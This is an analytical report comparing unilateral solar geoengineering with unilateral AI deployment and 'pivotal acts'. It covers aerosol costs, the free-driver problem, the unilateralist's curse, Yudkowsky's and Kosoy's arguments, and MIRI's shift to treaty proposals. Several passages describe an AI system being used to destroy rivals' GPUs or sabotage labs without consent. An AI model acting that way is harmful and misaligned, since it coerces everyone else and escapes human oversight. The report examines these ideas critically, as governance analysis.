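# Unilateral solar geoengineering as an analogy for unilateral AI deployment and pivotal acts

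## Solar geoengineering, pivotal acts and the case for comparing them

Solar geoengineering means deliberately reflecting some sunlight away from the Earth to cool it. Scientists also call it solar radiation modification or solar radiation management (SRM). They have discussed the idea since the 1960s, but no state has yet tried it at a scale that would change the climate. Much of the worry about it is political, because one capable state could change the temperature of the whole planet without anyone else's agreement.

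People who study artificial intelligence have a similar worry. Some of them expect transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world economy or the balance of power on the scale of an industrial revolution. A single company or government might build such a system first and release it without asking anybody. It might also use the system to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, which AI safety researchers call a pivotal act.

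The geoengineering debate is older than the AI debate and has more material to draw on, including cost estimates, climate models and simulated crises. How much of that material is useful for thinking about AI depends on how similar the two cases are.

### What stratospheric aerosol injection involves

The leading method is stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), in which aircraft release reflective particles, or gases that form them, in the upper atmosphere. Most designs release sulfur dioxide, which oxidises over about a month. The product quickly joins with water to form fine droplets of sulfuric acid, which scatter light (reviewed in Parson and Keith 2024, *Solar Geoengineering*). Volcanic eruptions put the same droplets in the same place, so researchers can check their models against a natural record. Reflecting roughly 1% of incoming sunlight back to space would be enough to noticeably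 affect the climate.

The method is cheap because the particles are released at high altitude. A particle released at ground level stays in the air for a few days, one in the upper part of the lower atmosphere for perhaps ten, and one at around 20 km for more than a year and a half. Particles scatter light about equally well at any height, so if they stay up a hundred times longer, the same cooling takes a hundredth of the material. Humanity already cools the planet by accident by emitting sulfur pollution near the ground, which does immense harm to health. SAI would produce the same cooling with a small fraction of the sulfur.

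The particles eventually fall out of the atmosphere, but the greenhouse gases remain. Whoever starts has to keep adding more particles for as long as they want the cooling, and suddenly stopping a large programme would quickly bring back the suppressed warming (the "termination shock").

Parson and Keith associate about 1 million tonnes of material a year with significant global cooling. Cooling by a full degree would take more. A reasonable range is 1 to 10 million tonnes of sulfur a year, or twice that weight if carried as sulfur dioxide. In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) estimate that a fast, large deployment would need a hundred or more specialised aircraft. Horton describes their scenario as 1°C of cooling by 2050 in a mailing-list thread, *New Paper on US, China, and Big Geoengineering* (2025). A heavier programme could need several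 hundred aircraft.

Nobody has these aircraft, and the ones that can fly above 20 km today carry only a few tons each. Parson and Keith are confident that manufacturers could build suitable ones from existing engine and airframe technology, but they allow one to two decades of development for a programme that aims for 1°C of cooling. Cooling of around 0.1°C could plausibly come within a decade.

Published cost estimates vary considerably, probably because they assume different amounts of cooling. Parson and Keith consider a programme that halts further warming after 2030 on a moderately low emissions path. It would cost a few billion dollars a year at first and about $10 billion a year by 2050, under 0.1% of world output. They also estimate that delivery would cost a few thousand dollars per ton. At that price, delivering ten million tonnes of material a year would cost tens of billions of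 dollars.

The benefits of SAI depend on how the deployer uses it. Recent model studies simulate SAI that offsets half or less of the warming and cools both hemispheres evenly. In these simulations, extreme heat, heavy rainfall, drought and sea-level rise all ease, while average and extreme temperature and rainfall move further from their pre-industrial state on less than 0.5% of the Earth's surface. Parson and Keith also cite an estimate that lives saved from heat would outnumber deaths from added air pollution and ozone loss by roughly a hundred to one. They find grounds for "cautious confidence" in the broad results but stress that these depend on partial, gradual and balanced use. Cooling one hemisphere much more than the other would shift the tropical rain belt and disrupt the climate over large areas. A state that acts alone would choose the amount, latitudes and material for everyone,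 as well as whether to do SAI at all.

### Unilateral deployment and the free driver

In SRM360's *Unilateral Deployment* (2024), an explainer for general readers, Joshua Horton defines unilateral deployment as one actor going ahead with SRM without broad, multilateral agreement. He counts deployment by a small club of states that ignores the rest of the world as a variant, so a group of states can also act unilaterally.

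The incentive behind the worry is the reverse of free riding. Each state pays for its own emissions cuts while the whole world shares the benefit, so everyone does too little. SAI is cheap enough that the state that wants the most cooling can supply it alone, and everyone else gets it too. Economists call that state the "free driver", an idea that Horton takes from the economist Martin Weitzman.

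Suppose three states share one atmosphere. The first wants no cooling, the second wants 0.5°C and the third wants 1.5°C. Suppose also that injections add up and cost almost nothing, and that no state can remove what another has injected. If the second state moves first and supplies 0.5°C, the third adds another 1.0°C. The second state now has three times the cooling it wanted, and it can only stop its own flights, after which the third makes up the difference. The third state ends up supplying the whole 1.5°C, which affects all three. With any number of states, the total cooling equals the largest amount that any one of them wants.

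One rough measure of the damage squares the gap between what each state wants and what it gets, then adds up the results. At 1.5°C the total is 2.25 + 1 + 0 = 3.25. A majority vote would have settled on the middle wish, 0.5°C, for a total of 0.25 + 0 + 1 = 1.25. Squaring the gaps is an arbitrary choice, but any measure that counts the three states equally and penalises distance will rank the two outcomes the same way.

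The free-driver model's conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. Horton says the model ignores real constraints on states, such as sanctions, diplomatic isolation and possibly military strikes. Martin and Moore, in the *Harvard International Law Journal*, describe the free-driver problem as a low direct cost combined with an immediate benefit to whoever acts. Horton thinks instead that the benefits would be uncertain, take years to arrive and go to the whole world, while the penalties would be prompt and fall on the deployer. If he is right, the incentive to act alone is weaker in practice than the model implies.

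The three states in the example disagree because they want different things, but shared aims would not remove the problem. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider agents who all care only about the common good, each of whom can act alone and relies on their own judgment. The group still acts more often than it should, because it takes only one over-optimistic member to act.

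### Pivotal acts, and the plainer case

The term "pivotal act" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone unless somebody prevents it. The *Pivotal act* page on Arbital, a now-defunct site for explaining technical ideas, defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Curing cancer would save millions of lives a year but would not qualify, because it would leave humanity's long-run prospects about the same. Delaying dangerous AI for five years would not qualify either, unless those who delayed it also had a plan to use the time to achieve lasting safety.

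Yudkowsky marked "pivotal act" as a "guarded" term, meaning that he asked people not to stretch it, but they did. According to the post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the definition dates from 2015, but the term only caught on around 2021, when MIRI published a series of conversations, and most people picked up the meaning from context without reading the definition. They understood it roughly as the introductory explainer *What are "pivotal acts"?* describes it, with somebody using powerful AI to take unilateral action that greatly reduces the danger from AI, usually by slowing AI progress or limiting who can build dangerous systems. The standard example is an AI that systematically destroys the computing hardware needed for further development.

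Yudkowsky's one-line definition mentions neither AI nor a lone actor, so a treaty could in principle qualify. The looser sense includes both, but it also covers acts that only cause delay. For the comparison with geoengineering, this report combines the two senses and uses "pivotal act" to mean a single act, made possible by powerful AI, that stops others from building dangerous AI and so ends the risk period. The risk period is the time during which some actor could build an AI that causes a global catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it.

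A pivotal act differs from ordinary unilateral deployment, in which a company or state releases or uses a transformative system without the consent of the people it affects. Suppose a firm starts selling a system that can do most office work. Every labour market in the world has to adjust, and hardly anyone had a say, but the firm has not stopped anyone from doing anything, and its rivals can release their own versions next month. If a government instead uses the same system to disable every other country's AI data centres, the purpose of the act is to coerce those countries.

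SAI's motive is close to that of a pivotal act, since the deployer wants to head off a disaster that the ordinary process is failing to prevent. Its mechanism is closer to the office-work release, because cooling the planet leaves every other state free to keep burning coal or to add cooling of its own. A true counterpart to the pivotal act would be a state that cools the planet and also grounds everyone else's aircraft. This distinction appears in neither literature. It comes from comparing the definitions, and it means some lessons from geoengineering will apply to one kind of unilateral AI action but not the other.

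### Four features in common

Solar geoengineering and pivotal acts can be compared because in each case one actor could carry out the act alone, the cost is small relative to the effect, the effect reaches everyone, and the act is hard to undo. The evidence for these features is much better for geoengineering.

The claim that one actor is enough rests on more concrete evidence for SAI than for a pivotal act. Aerospace engineers can describe the aircraft SAI would need, and Horton, Smith and Keith count ten states able to build them, of which they think only two could persist against strong opposition. Nobody has anything like a costed design for a pivotal act, and the argument that one actor could carry it out starts from assumed capabilities of a future system. The claim is better supported for ordinary AI releases than for pivotal acts, since AI companies already release new models without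 asking the rest of the world.

The most quoted cost comparison comes from *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by Jeffrey Heninger for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. He estimates that SAI would directly cost $1–10 billion a year and bring global benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, about a thousand times as much. He expects the benefits of human-level AI to exceed its direct costs by orders of magnitude as well. But a country that deployed SAI would receive only part of the global benefit, and Heninger estimates that one large country would have a modest net gain of about $10 billion a year. AI developers may be able to keep more of the gain for themselves, but their costs have risen steeply since he wrote.

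The claim that everyone feels the effect is the least disputed of the four. Parson and Keith state that no SRM method can make a sustained, significant change to one region's climate without effects elsewhere, and they conclude that every nation has a legitimate claim to take part in decisions about SAI. Transformative AI has worldwide effects by definition, so the claim is true of it but not very informative, because nobody knows whether a particular system will be transformative until someone uses it. A pivotal act would bind everyone who might want to build a powerful AI.

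The parallel is weakest on reversibility. SAI particles are gone within a few years, and the danger is the warming that would follow if the cooling stopped. AI software is easy to copy, and its maker cannot recall it once others have the files. A successful pivotal act is also meant to last. Both kinds of act are therefore hard to reverse, but for largely unrelated reasons. Heninger's list of similarities between geoengineering and AI includes unclear governance but not irreversibility, though he counts lock-in among the risks of geoengineering. He is right that governance is unclear today, but treaties could change that, whereas the four features compared here belong to the acts themselves.

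### Earlier comparisons

Few people have compared the two cases, and those who have did so briefly. Parson and Jesse Reynolds came close in 2021 with *What if someone just does it?*, published on Legal Planet. They report on a scenario exercise about unauthorised deployment and liken the problem to technology forecasting, emergency preparedness and military planning, but they do not mention AI. They also doubt that analogies from other fields can help much with questions this new.

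Heninger's case study compares geoengineering with AI directly, but to answer a different question. AI Impacts wanted to know whether people ever leave a valuable technology alone, since that would suggest that human-level AI could be feasible and still go unbuilt. Geoengineering was one of its examples. Heninger argues that nobody has done it because opponents stopped the research and large countries are unwilling to deploy something that no one has tested outdoors. Only a short passage at the end deals with AI, mostly by listing similarities and differences. His colleague Korzekwa (2023) discussed the lessons at more length in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* and was open about his doubts. His biggest doubt was whether any single actor stood to gain enough from these technologies for leaving them alone to count as restraint.

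Writers on solar geoengineering also draw lessons from AI. In *When Governance Lags*, written for the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering (DSG), Peterson and Nicholson (2026) announce a series comparing SRM with AI, gene editing and carbon dioxide removal. They give AI two sentences, citing it as an example of how hard it is to seek security and exercise restraint, and of how governance struggles when several disruptive technologies arrive at once. They offer their analogies as "orientation rather than prediction". On a separate resource page, *Governance Analogies from High-Risk Technologies*, DSG acknowledges that none of its analogies is perfect and notes that binding law could prevent unilateral SRM but might take decades to build.

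None of this is about pivotal acts. The two literatures developed separately, so any claim that the geoengineering debate bears on pivotal acts is an inference.

### What an analogy can show

The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons has had far more attention than the one with solar geoengineering, and it gives some idea of what to expect. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy usually argue that the technologies are too different, because uranium is a physical material that inspectors can track, while AI is software with thousands of ordinary uses. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that they matter less than the critics think, because most of the works don't simply apply a nuclear policy to AI.

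Some writers borrow concepts from nuclear strategy. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals deter each other from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Others draw warnings from nuclear history. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected it, on one reading because it looked like a way to make American dominance permanent. Anyone drafting an AI agreement that would freeze one country's lead can learn from this without believing that chips are like uranium. A third group argues that because serious people once proposed an international monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities, equally ambitious proposals for AI can at least be discussed. But Hatz says that moving an actual policy or institution from one field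 to the other does require the two cases to be closely similar.

She also relays some limits that apply to every use. No one can rerun history with different choices, there was only one nuclear age to learn from, and the surviving record may be biased.

The geoengineering analogy has less evidence behind it than the nuclear one, which draws on events that happened. Nobody has ever carried out a large deployment of stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), with or without permission. The field has models, legal argument, simulation exercises, and a record of people holding back. A comparison of SAI with a pivotal act is therefore between two hypotheticals. It can provide concepts and warnings, but not evidence about how such an episode ends.

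A lesson from one case applies to the other only if both share the feature that produces it. An overall impression of similarity or difference is not a sensible test.

Heninger's main finding, that preventing research can prevent implementation, shows how the test works. Before 2006, scientists published one or two papers a year on geoengineering. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate, broke the taboo with an essay, and by 2009 they were publishing over 50 a year. The taboo had held because the research community was small, it depended on public money, and a few respected people could set its norms. AI research now has none of these features. Korzekwa has the same worry, citing the size of the existing field and the number of people who have built careers in it. He still expects the general power of social norms to carry over. That lesson is more modest, and it relies on a more common feature,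 that companies and officials care about their standing.

The free-driver mechanism fits AI better. It requires a level that everyone shares, actors who can raise it cheaply, and no way for others to bring it back down. The risk of a global AI catastrophe is shared in this sense, and the least cautious developer able to build a dangerous system would set it for everyone. Whether developers can raise it cheaply is more doubtful, given what the largest AI systems cost to build. The AI case differs on the last condition, because a pivotal act is an attempt to bring the risk back down by force. In geoengineering, the lone actor to fear is the free driver, but in AI it could also be the actor who tries to stop the free driver, and each might sincerely believe it was the one doing the stopping.

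## The argument that one actor may have to act alone

People who defend acting alone usually argue that every other course ends in disaster, so a careful actor who can prevent the disaster should do so without permission. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known version of this argument for AI. Most writers who spell out a similar argument for solar geoengineering are warning against it.

### Yudkowsky's case for a large act

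In 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. Most of them concern alignment, the problem of getting an AI to act as its makers intend. He said he would accept a powerful AI that carried out one large, world-saving task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought even this very low standard was out of reach on the current path, because developers would have to succeed the first time they ran an AI able to kill everyone, with nobody left to learn from a failure.

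Yudkowsky's argument for a pivotal act begins with the number of actors who could build dangerous AI. The chips are everywhere, and researchers keep improving their methods and publishing them. He guessed that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too, and that ever weaker actors would follow. If the leader decides not to build such a system, others can still build one, so the decision doesn't protect anyone for long. He gave Facebook's AI lab as an example of a large developer whose leaders openly disdained talk of safety.

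He also doubted that agreement would come in time. He argued that if all the powerful developers stopped together, they would only delay the moment when somebody else succeeded. To remove the danger, people would have to stop progress in both chips and software worldwide, and he saw no cooperation remotely like that.

Yudkowsky argued that a careful developer cannot get by with a modest AI that is too weak to be dangerous. A sponge is also safe, he said, but owning one does not stop a rival from destroying the world six months later. He denied that any "pivotal weak act" exists. People cannot stop rival developers today because the rivals are about as capable as they are and don't want to stop. An AI that could overcome such opposition would have to do things people cannot do, and he thought any AI that powerful would be dangerous if its makers had not aligned it. On this argument, the first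 careful developer has to do something large while few others have comparable systems.

His example of a large enough act was to "burn all GPUs", the graphics processors on which developers train AI. This would require tiny machines that hunt down chips all over the world, and he thought an AI directing them would be needlessly hard to align. He chose the example because he thought every act that would work was too politically sensitive to mention, and he could honestly say he was not proposing this one. It also gave a rough measure of how powerful an AI would have to be, set slightly above what the real task would need. If somebody offered a method of alignment, he could ask whether it would work on an AI capable of burning all GPUs.

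The claim that no weak act would suffice seems to me the most doubtful step, since it rests partly on people having looked for one and not found it. Critics reply that one heroic intervention rarely makes a technology safe, and that engineers protect a nuclear power station with many layers of safeguards. Defenders answer that AI is a new kind of event, and that small improvements may never add up to enough to end the risk period. Andrew Critch, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, proposes spreading the work over many people and institutions. Yudkowsky also assumed that other actors' opposition would not change, but if the major governments wanted to control AI chips, they could do much of the enforcement with inspectors and customs officers.

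### Kosoy's defence

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, agrees with critics of pivotal acts that a project planning to override the law with a powerful AI looks hostile to almost everyone, and that others may move against it before it acts. But she says the critics tend to assume that several developers will advance slowly and side by side. She asks what a decent project should do if rapid AI progress puts it far ahead of the others, and it can build an aligned system but cannot assemble a multinational effort.

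Her main rule is that the project should commit never to make anyone predictably regret supporting it or failing to oppose it. The project would obey international law, and local law where the two are consistent. It could hand out cures and cheap food, build space colonies that most people could join, and compensate economies that it disrupted. It would stay out of wars except to prevent massive violations of human rights. It could break the law to prevent a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war, but only as far as necessary. For instance, if a lab were about to build an AI that would kill millions, and neither persuasion nor the authorities could stop it in time, the project could sabotage the lab.

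This is much milder than burning all GPUs, because the project uses force only against a particular lab at a particular moment. Kosoy admits that her proposal requires a stronger assumption about alignment. Yudkowsky's developer needs an AI that can do one narrow task without killing everyone, while hers needs an AI that understands the commitments and finds plans that respect them. She believes aligning a fully general system may be easier, which is a minority position among people who use the term "pivotal act".

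One critic asked how anyone could know beforehand that a single project can pull so far ahead. Kosoy replied that the project would only need to know that its own AI was aligned, based on detailed mathematical theory whose assumptions experiments had confirmed. The critic was more worried about the general policy, because a person convinced that the world is ending may choose a plan that slightly improves humanity's chances if one project dominates but does enormous damage if several are competing. If a project keeps Kosoy's commitments, they exclude many such plans.

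Her main rule is also demanding when applied to geoengineering, though she doesn't apply it there herself. In the earlier example of three states, the second wanted 0.5°C of cooling and got 1.5°C, so it would regret not having opposed the third. A lone deployer could follow the rule only by stopping at a level the others could accept.

### The emergency argument for cooling alone

Edward Parson and Jesse Reynolds describe on Legal Planet how a government might come to cool the planet without permission. First, opponents block research on solar geoengineering and on rules for it, so knowledge stays crude. Climate change then gets much worse, because emissions are cut slowly or the remaining scientific uncertainties turn out badly, and some countries suffer harm they judge intolerable. By then, cutting emissions and removing carbon dioxide from the air cannot bring relief fast enough, and adaptation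 may be overwhelmed. Parson and Reynolds expect that a government facing this might go ahead despite how little anyone knew.

They find this prospect frightening and want governments to prepare for it, but their account can easily be turned into a justification for acting alone. The argument starts with a country facing lethal heat that did not cause most of the warming and could barely change it by cutting its own emissions. Its government has a duty to keep its people alive. More people die every year that it waits for consensus, and a rule that everyone must agree gives a veto to the countries that suffer least. If the cooling would also prevent far more deaths abroad than it caused, as Parson and Keith's mortality estimate suggests for moderate and balanced use, then refusing to act looks like the choice that needs defending.

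The weak point of this argument is that the aircraft would take years to develop, so a government could not respond to a deadly summer by cooling the planet before the next one. It would have to start preparing years earlier, and it could negotiate during that time. An emergency might justify flying the aircraft before the talks succeed, but it is a poor excuse for never having started them.

### Which premises match

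Both arguments start from a failure of the ordinary process, and in both the actor claims that delay does harm. But the differences between the two cases mostly make acting alone on AI easier to defend as necessary and harder to defend for its effects on other people. This comparison is mine; neither Yudkowsky nor Parson and Reynolds draw it.

The premise that one actor's restraint does not bind the others is much stronger for AI than for geoengineering. If Yudkowsky is right, a single reckless developer can kill everyone, so a careful developer's restraint leaves the decision to whoever cares least. Warming, by contrast, comes from all countries' combined emissions, and no single country decides how bad it gets. A state that declines to cool the planet does leave other states free to do so. But cooling first would not stop them, because a state that wanted more cooling could add it.

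A state can begin geoengineering with a tenth of a degree of cooling, watch the results and adjust, so the premise that only a large act will do does not hold there. A small programme can also serve political aims, and Parson and Reynolds concluded from their 2019 scenario exercise that the first steps of a lone deployment would more likely serve those than environmental ones. Yudkowsky's developer cannot start small, because rivals would notice a failed attempt to burn a tenth of the world's GPUs, and he stressed that nobody gets a thousand tries.

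Solar geoengineering also differs from a pivotal act in that it treats a symptom and leaves other countries free to act, while a pivotal act targets the cause, other people's ability to build AI. A government could defend cooling the planet alone as protecting its own people, with side effects on others. A developer who disables everyone else's chips cannot call their loss a side effect, because the act works by causing it.

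The two cases also differ in who created the emergency. The heat-stricken country in the geoengineering argument is largely a victim of other people's emissions, whereas a developer able to carry out a pivotal act got there by building the world's most powerful AI, and so contributed to the race it proposes to end. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen without him. Developers who reason this way can each believe they are the careful one while together creating the danger they cite.

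### The unilateralist's curse

The best-known objection to acting alone is the unilateralist's curse, described by Bostrom and colleagues, who used geoengineering as one of their examples. Even when everyone means well, one over-optimistic actor is enough to bring about a harmful act. The chance of such an act grows with the number of actors who rely on their own private judgment, according to *Unilateralist's curse*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement.

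Suppose five actors can each carry out a dangerous act, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe and going ahead. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one acts is about 41%. With two actors it would be 19%, and with ten it would be 65%. If all five relied on the same model, their errors would coincide and the chance would fall towards 10%.

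Stuart Armstrong (2016) illustrates the unilateralist's curse with the example of putting sulphates in the stratosphere. If each country weighs the costs and benefits by itself, the one with the lowest estimate of the costs and the highest estimate of the benefits will probably start. He thinks most cities could afford a programme, which would make it almost certain that somebody starts one. He seems to overestimate how many actors could do this, because a lasting programme would need aircraft and protection from opponents. But having fewer capable actors would only weaken the curse, not remove it.

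Armstrong's remedy comes from auctions. When bidders are unsure what an item is worth, the winner tends to be the one who overestimated it most, so sensible bidders lower their bids. An actor who could deploy alone should lower its estimate of the benefits in the same way. The LessWrong post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that people wrongly treat the curse as a flaw inherent in agents. I think this is right in theory, since actors who understand the problem can correct for it. But the actor who goes ahead is likely to be one who corrected too little.

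Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", which discourages acting alone. If the five actors in the example required three votes, a dangerous act would go ahead less than 1% of the time. If the act were safe and each actor had a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, the majority would also block it less than 1% of the time. But if the vote had to be unanimous, there would again be a 41% chance that at least one actor wrongly blocked it. The heat-stricken government can therefore fairly object to waiting for everyone to agree, but not to waiting for a majority.

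The critical essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes Bostrom and colleagues' concession that history does not clearly support their principle of conformity. Many valuable things began with someone who ignored the consensus. This counts against a general rule of conformity, but it is weak evidence about acts that could kill everyone or change the whole climate, because people survived past failures and could usually undo them or learn from them.

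### When inaction is worse

A stronger reply from Yudkowsky's defenders is that refusing to act also leaves the outcome to somebody's bad judgment. The arithmetic of the unilateralist's curse supports them. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging their own system safe and releasing something lethal, the chance of disaster is 41%. If the most careful developer withdraws, the chance is still 34%, and the cumulative chance rises each year the other four face the same decision.

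Even if a successful pivotal act would remove the danger completely and do no other harm, this argument justifies one only if the act is less likely to cause a catastrophe than inaction is. Yudkowsky thought catastrophe was almost certain by default, which explains why he would accept nearly a 50% chance of killing a billion people. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and at that figure the same gamble would be indefensible.

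The actor also has difficulty judging how likely the act is to go wrong. Suppose a developer initially thinks its AI is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, then runs a check that gives the right answer nine times out of ten. If the AI passes, there is still a 10% chance that it is unsafe. Now suppose four other actors had the same option, ran equally good and independent checks, and declined. Together, the five results make the odds 729 to 1 that the act is unsafe, and the developer should drop the idea. But if the developer is the first to have the option, nobody has declined yet, so it learns nothing from others' inaction. The first mover in Yudkowsky's argument is in this position, so the curse has less force there than in geoengineering, where several states could consider the same plan for years and decide against it.

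But Yudkowsky's pessimism about alignment makes the check less reassuring. If the developer starts out 90% sure that its AI is unsafe, the same successful check still leaves a 50% chance that the AI is unsafe. The difficulty of alignment makes doing nothing look so dangerous, but it also makes the act dangerous. The reply therefore holds only if catastrophe is likely without the act, the act would stop the reckless developers for good, the actor has evidence about its own system that would persuade an informed outsider, and no joint remedy could work in time.

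The reply is weaker for geoengineering, because an actor that cooled the planet on its own would not prevent a more reckless actor from doing so too. Cooling might still save lives during severe heat, and a government could defend it on that ground alone.

### How the advocates' position has changed

MIRI, Yudkowsky's organisation, no longer puts its main hope in a developer with an aligned AI. In 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. In the article, republished as *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he also asked for immediate multinational agreements, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and for the tracking of every GPU sold. He still expected force to be needed, but by states upholding a ban, which he said should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike if necessary.

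*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024), by MIRI's chief executive, explains the change. Until recently, MIRI had had "much more hope" in using an aligned AI to stop the spread of dangerous AI than in a global agreement, which seemed obviously difficult to reach and enforce. It then became less hopeful that a technical solution would come in time, and found the public and policymakers more receptive to its warnings than it had expected. Bourgon still thought that policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but that every other known plan was even less likely to. As a fallback he proposed an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means for governments to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field if they later decided to. Both of his reasons for the change concern which plan might work, not whether a lone developer would have the right to act.

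By 2025 MIRI had also ruled out plans between a lone developer and a worldwide ban. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), its researchers judged that an American national project seeking unilateral control over AI carried an unacceptable risk. That September MIRI (2025) concluded that a single project under tight international control, with all other development banned, would by far most likely end with everyone dead. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares explain why in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that cooperation would not make researchers able to build AI safely, just as a committee of alchemists cannot turn lead into gold any better than one alchemist can. They also doubt that the head of such a project would keep saying no for decades to researchers who promised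 to cure cancer. Their conclusion, that "it doesn't matter who's in charge", is hard to reconcile with a plan that depends on the most careful developer building powerful AI first.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI wrote the alternative up as a draft treaty in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans the largest training runs and restricts research aimed at superintelligence, possibly for decades. They keep Yudkowsky's premise that one actor's restraint does not bind the others, and estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pact between the two countries with no enforcement elsewhere would last until the next closest developer caught up, probably a couple of years. Yudkowsky used similar reasoning in 2022 to argue that a lone developer had to do something drastic, while Scher and colleagues use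 it to argue that a treaty has to cover everyone.

Yudkowsky has since gone further in rejecting private action. After somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, he wrote in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that unlawful violence would not stop AI and would harm the cause. The only force that could solve the problem, he argued, was "state-backed universal conditional applications of force meant to be predictable and avoided". A surprise attack by one company on the world's chips would meet almost none of those conditions. MIRI now campaigns for lawful state action, and its *Announcing* (2026) mentions an opinion piece in *The Hill* that urged the US government to lead in coordinating a global halt. When Scher and colleagues published their draft treaty in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still wrote that the political will for it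 did not exist.

The halt would still involve coercion. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine the leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom announcing that they will treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives. They expect that even a leader who disagreed would not want to test such a coalition. Horton considers it unilateral when a small club of states cools the planet while ignoring everyone else. MIRI's proposed coalition would be less unilateral than that because it would invite all countries to join, but those that declined would still have to obey the ban.

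## The argument that everyone affected must have a say

Opponents of unilateral solar geoengineering disagree about the alternative. Some want governments to ban it for everyone, while others would allow it if the right group of people decided on it together. In a joint decision, a country suffering deadly heat could argue its case and might get some cooling, which a ban would rule out.

### Forbidding the act

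Biermann, Oomen and colleagues (2022) make the best-known call for prohibition in *Solar geoengineering*. They argue that governments cannot run a planet-wide cooling programme in an inclusive and just way within the present international political system. On this argument, favourable results from climate models would not be enough to justify the programme, because the problem is who would control it.

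An open letter accompanying the article made five demands. *Solar radiation management* (Jinnah and Dove, 2025), a history of attempts to govern the field, lists them as no public funding, no outdoor experiments, no patents, no deployment, and no acceptance of geoengineering as a policy option in international bodies. The last demand extends to the assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. More than 600 academics from 65 countries had signed the letter by January 2026, according to the campaign's own page, *Who opposes solar geoengineering*. African environment ministers called for a non-use agreement in August 2023.

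In 2010, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that protects species and ecosystems, adopted a decision on geoengineering. Jinnah and Dove explain why it is not the ban that writers often take it for. The parties only "invited" governments to ensure that no climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place while there are no effective global controls, whereas a binding text would have said "shall". The decision also leaves out small experiments that would not affect biodiversity, and the United States, where much of the research happens, has never joined the convention.

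In April 2026 national ministers in the Council of the European Union called for a moratorium on deployment. A moratorium can later be lifted, so this is a weaker position than renouncing geoengineering, and it addresses research less fully. In *From moratorium to mandate*, the think tank Centre for Future Generations welcomed the ministers' commitment to discuss international governance but urged them not to let a moratorium on deployment become one on research.

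The most developed legal case for prohibition appeared in November 2026, in an article by Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh of the University of Amsterdam and an international group of co-authors. It rests on precaution, the idea that states should guard against serious harm before the science is certain. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026), the group argues that international courts have recently confirmed that precaution is part of the care states owe, and that precaution normally holds an activity back until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable. The group says nobody can gather that evidence safely for solar geoengineering, because a programme large enough to provide it would impose the risks it was meant to measure. It concludes that states should not develop the technology, test it outdoors or deploy it, though general climate research can continue.

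The claim about evidence is the step most open to doubt. Wolfgang Cramer, an ecologist and co-author, says that only full-scale deployment could show what the technology would do to the climate and to ecosystems. He is right that releasing a few kilograms of particles reveals nothing about monsoons. But a programme could begin with a tenth of a degree of cooling, and volcanic eruptions provide some evidence without an experiment. Neither would show the effects of decades of continuous use, and a country might wait many years to learn whether a small programme had changed its rainfall. The evidence available before full-scale deployment would therefore be incomplete, which is a weaker objection than Cramer's.

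Proponents of geoengineering also present it as a precaution, an irony that *Geoengineering, the precautionary principle and the search for climate safety* (2025) notes. Wewerinke-Singh replies that geoengineering would hide the warming without addressing its cause and make it easier to keep emitting. This is a good argument about long-term climate policy, but it does little for people who would die of heat in the meantime.

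Parson, Buck and colleagues (2024) object mainly to the restrictions on research and discussion, which they say would deprive future policymakers of knowledge and capability. (Jinnah is a co-author, so her history of the field comes from a critic of the non-use campaign.) Their objection matters most if the prohibition fails, because a desperate government that cooled the planet anyway would know less about how to limit the damage.

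The Amsterdam group thinks the call for more research comes from several misconceptions, including the idea that taking part in the governance of research can substitute for the power to decide. This criticism applies fairly to many consultation exercises, since a seat on an advisory panel doesn't give anyone the power to refuse.

The AI counterpart is MIRI's proposed ban on superintelligence. Yudkowsky's claim that developers must succeed on the first try parallels the Amsterdam argument, because in both cases the only conclusive test could itself cause the disaster. This parallel is an inference, since neither side cites the other.

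### Deciding together

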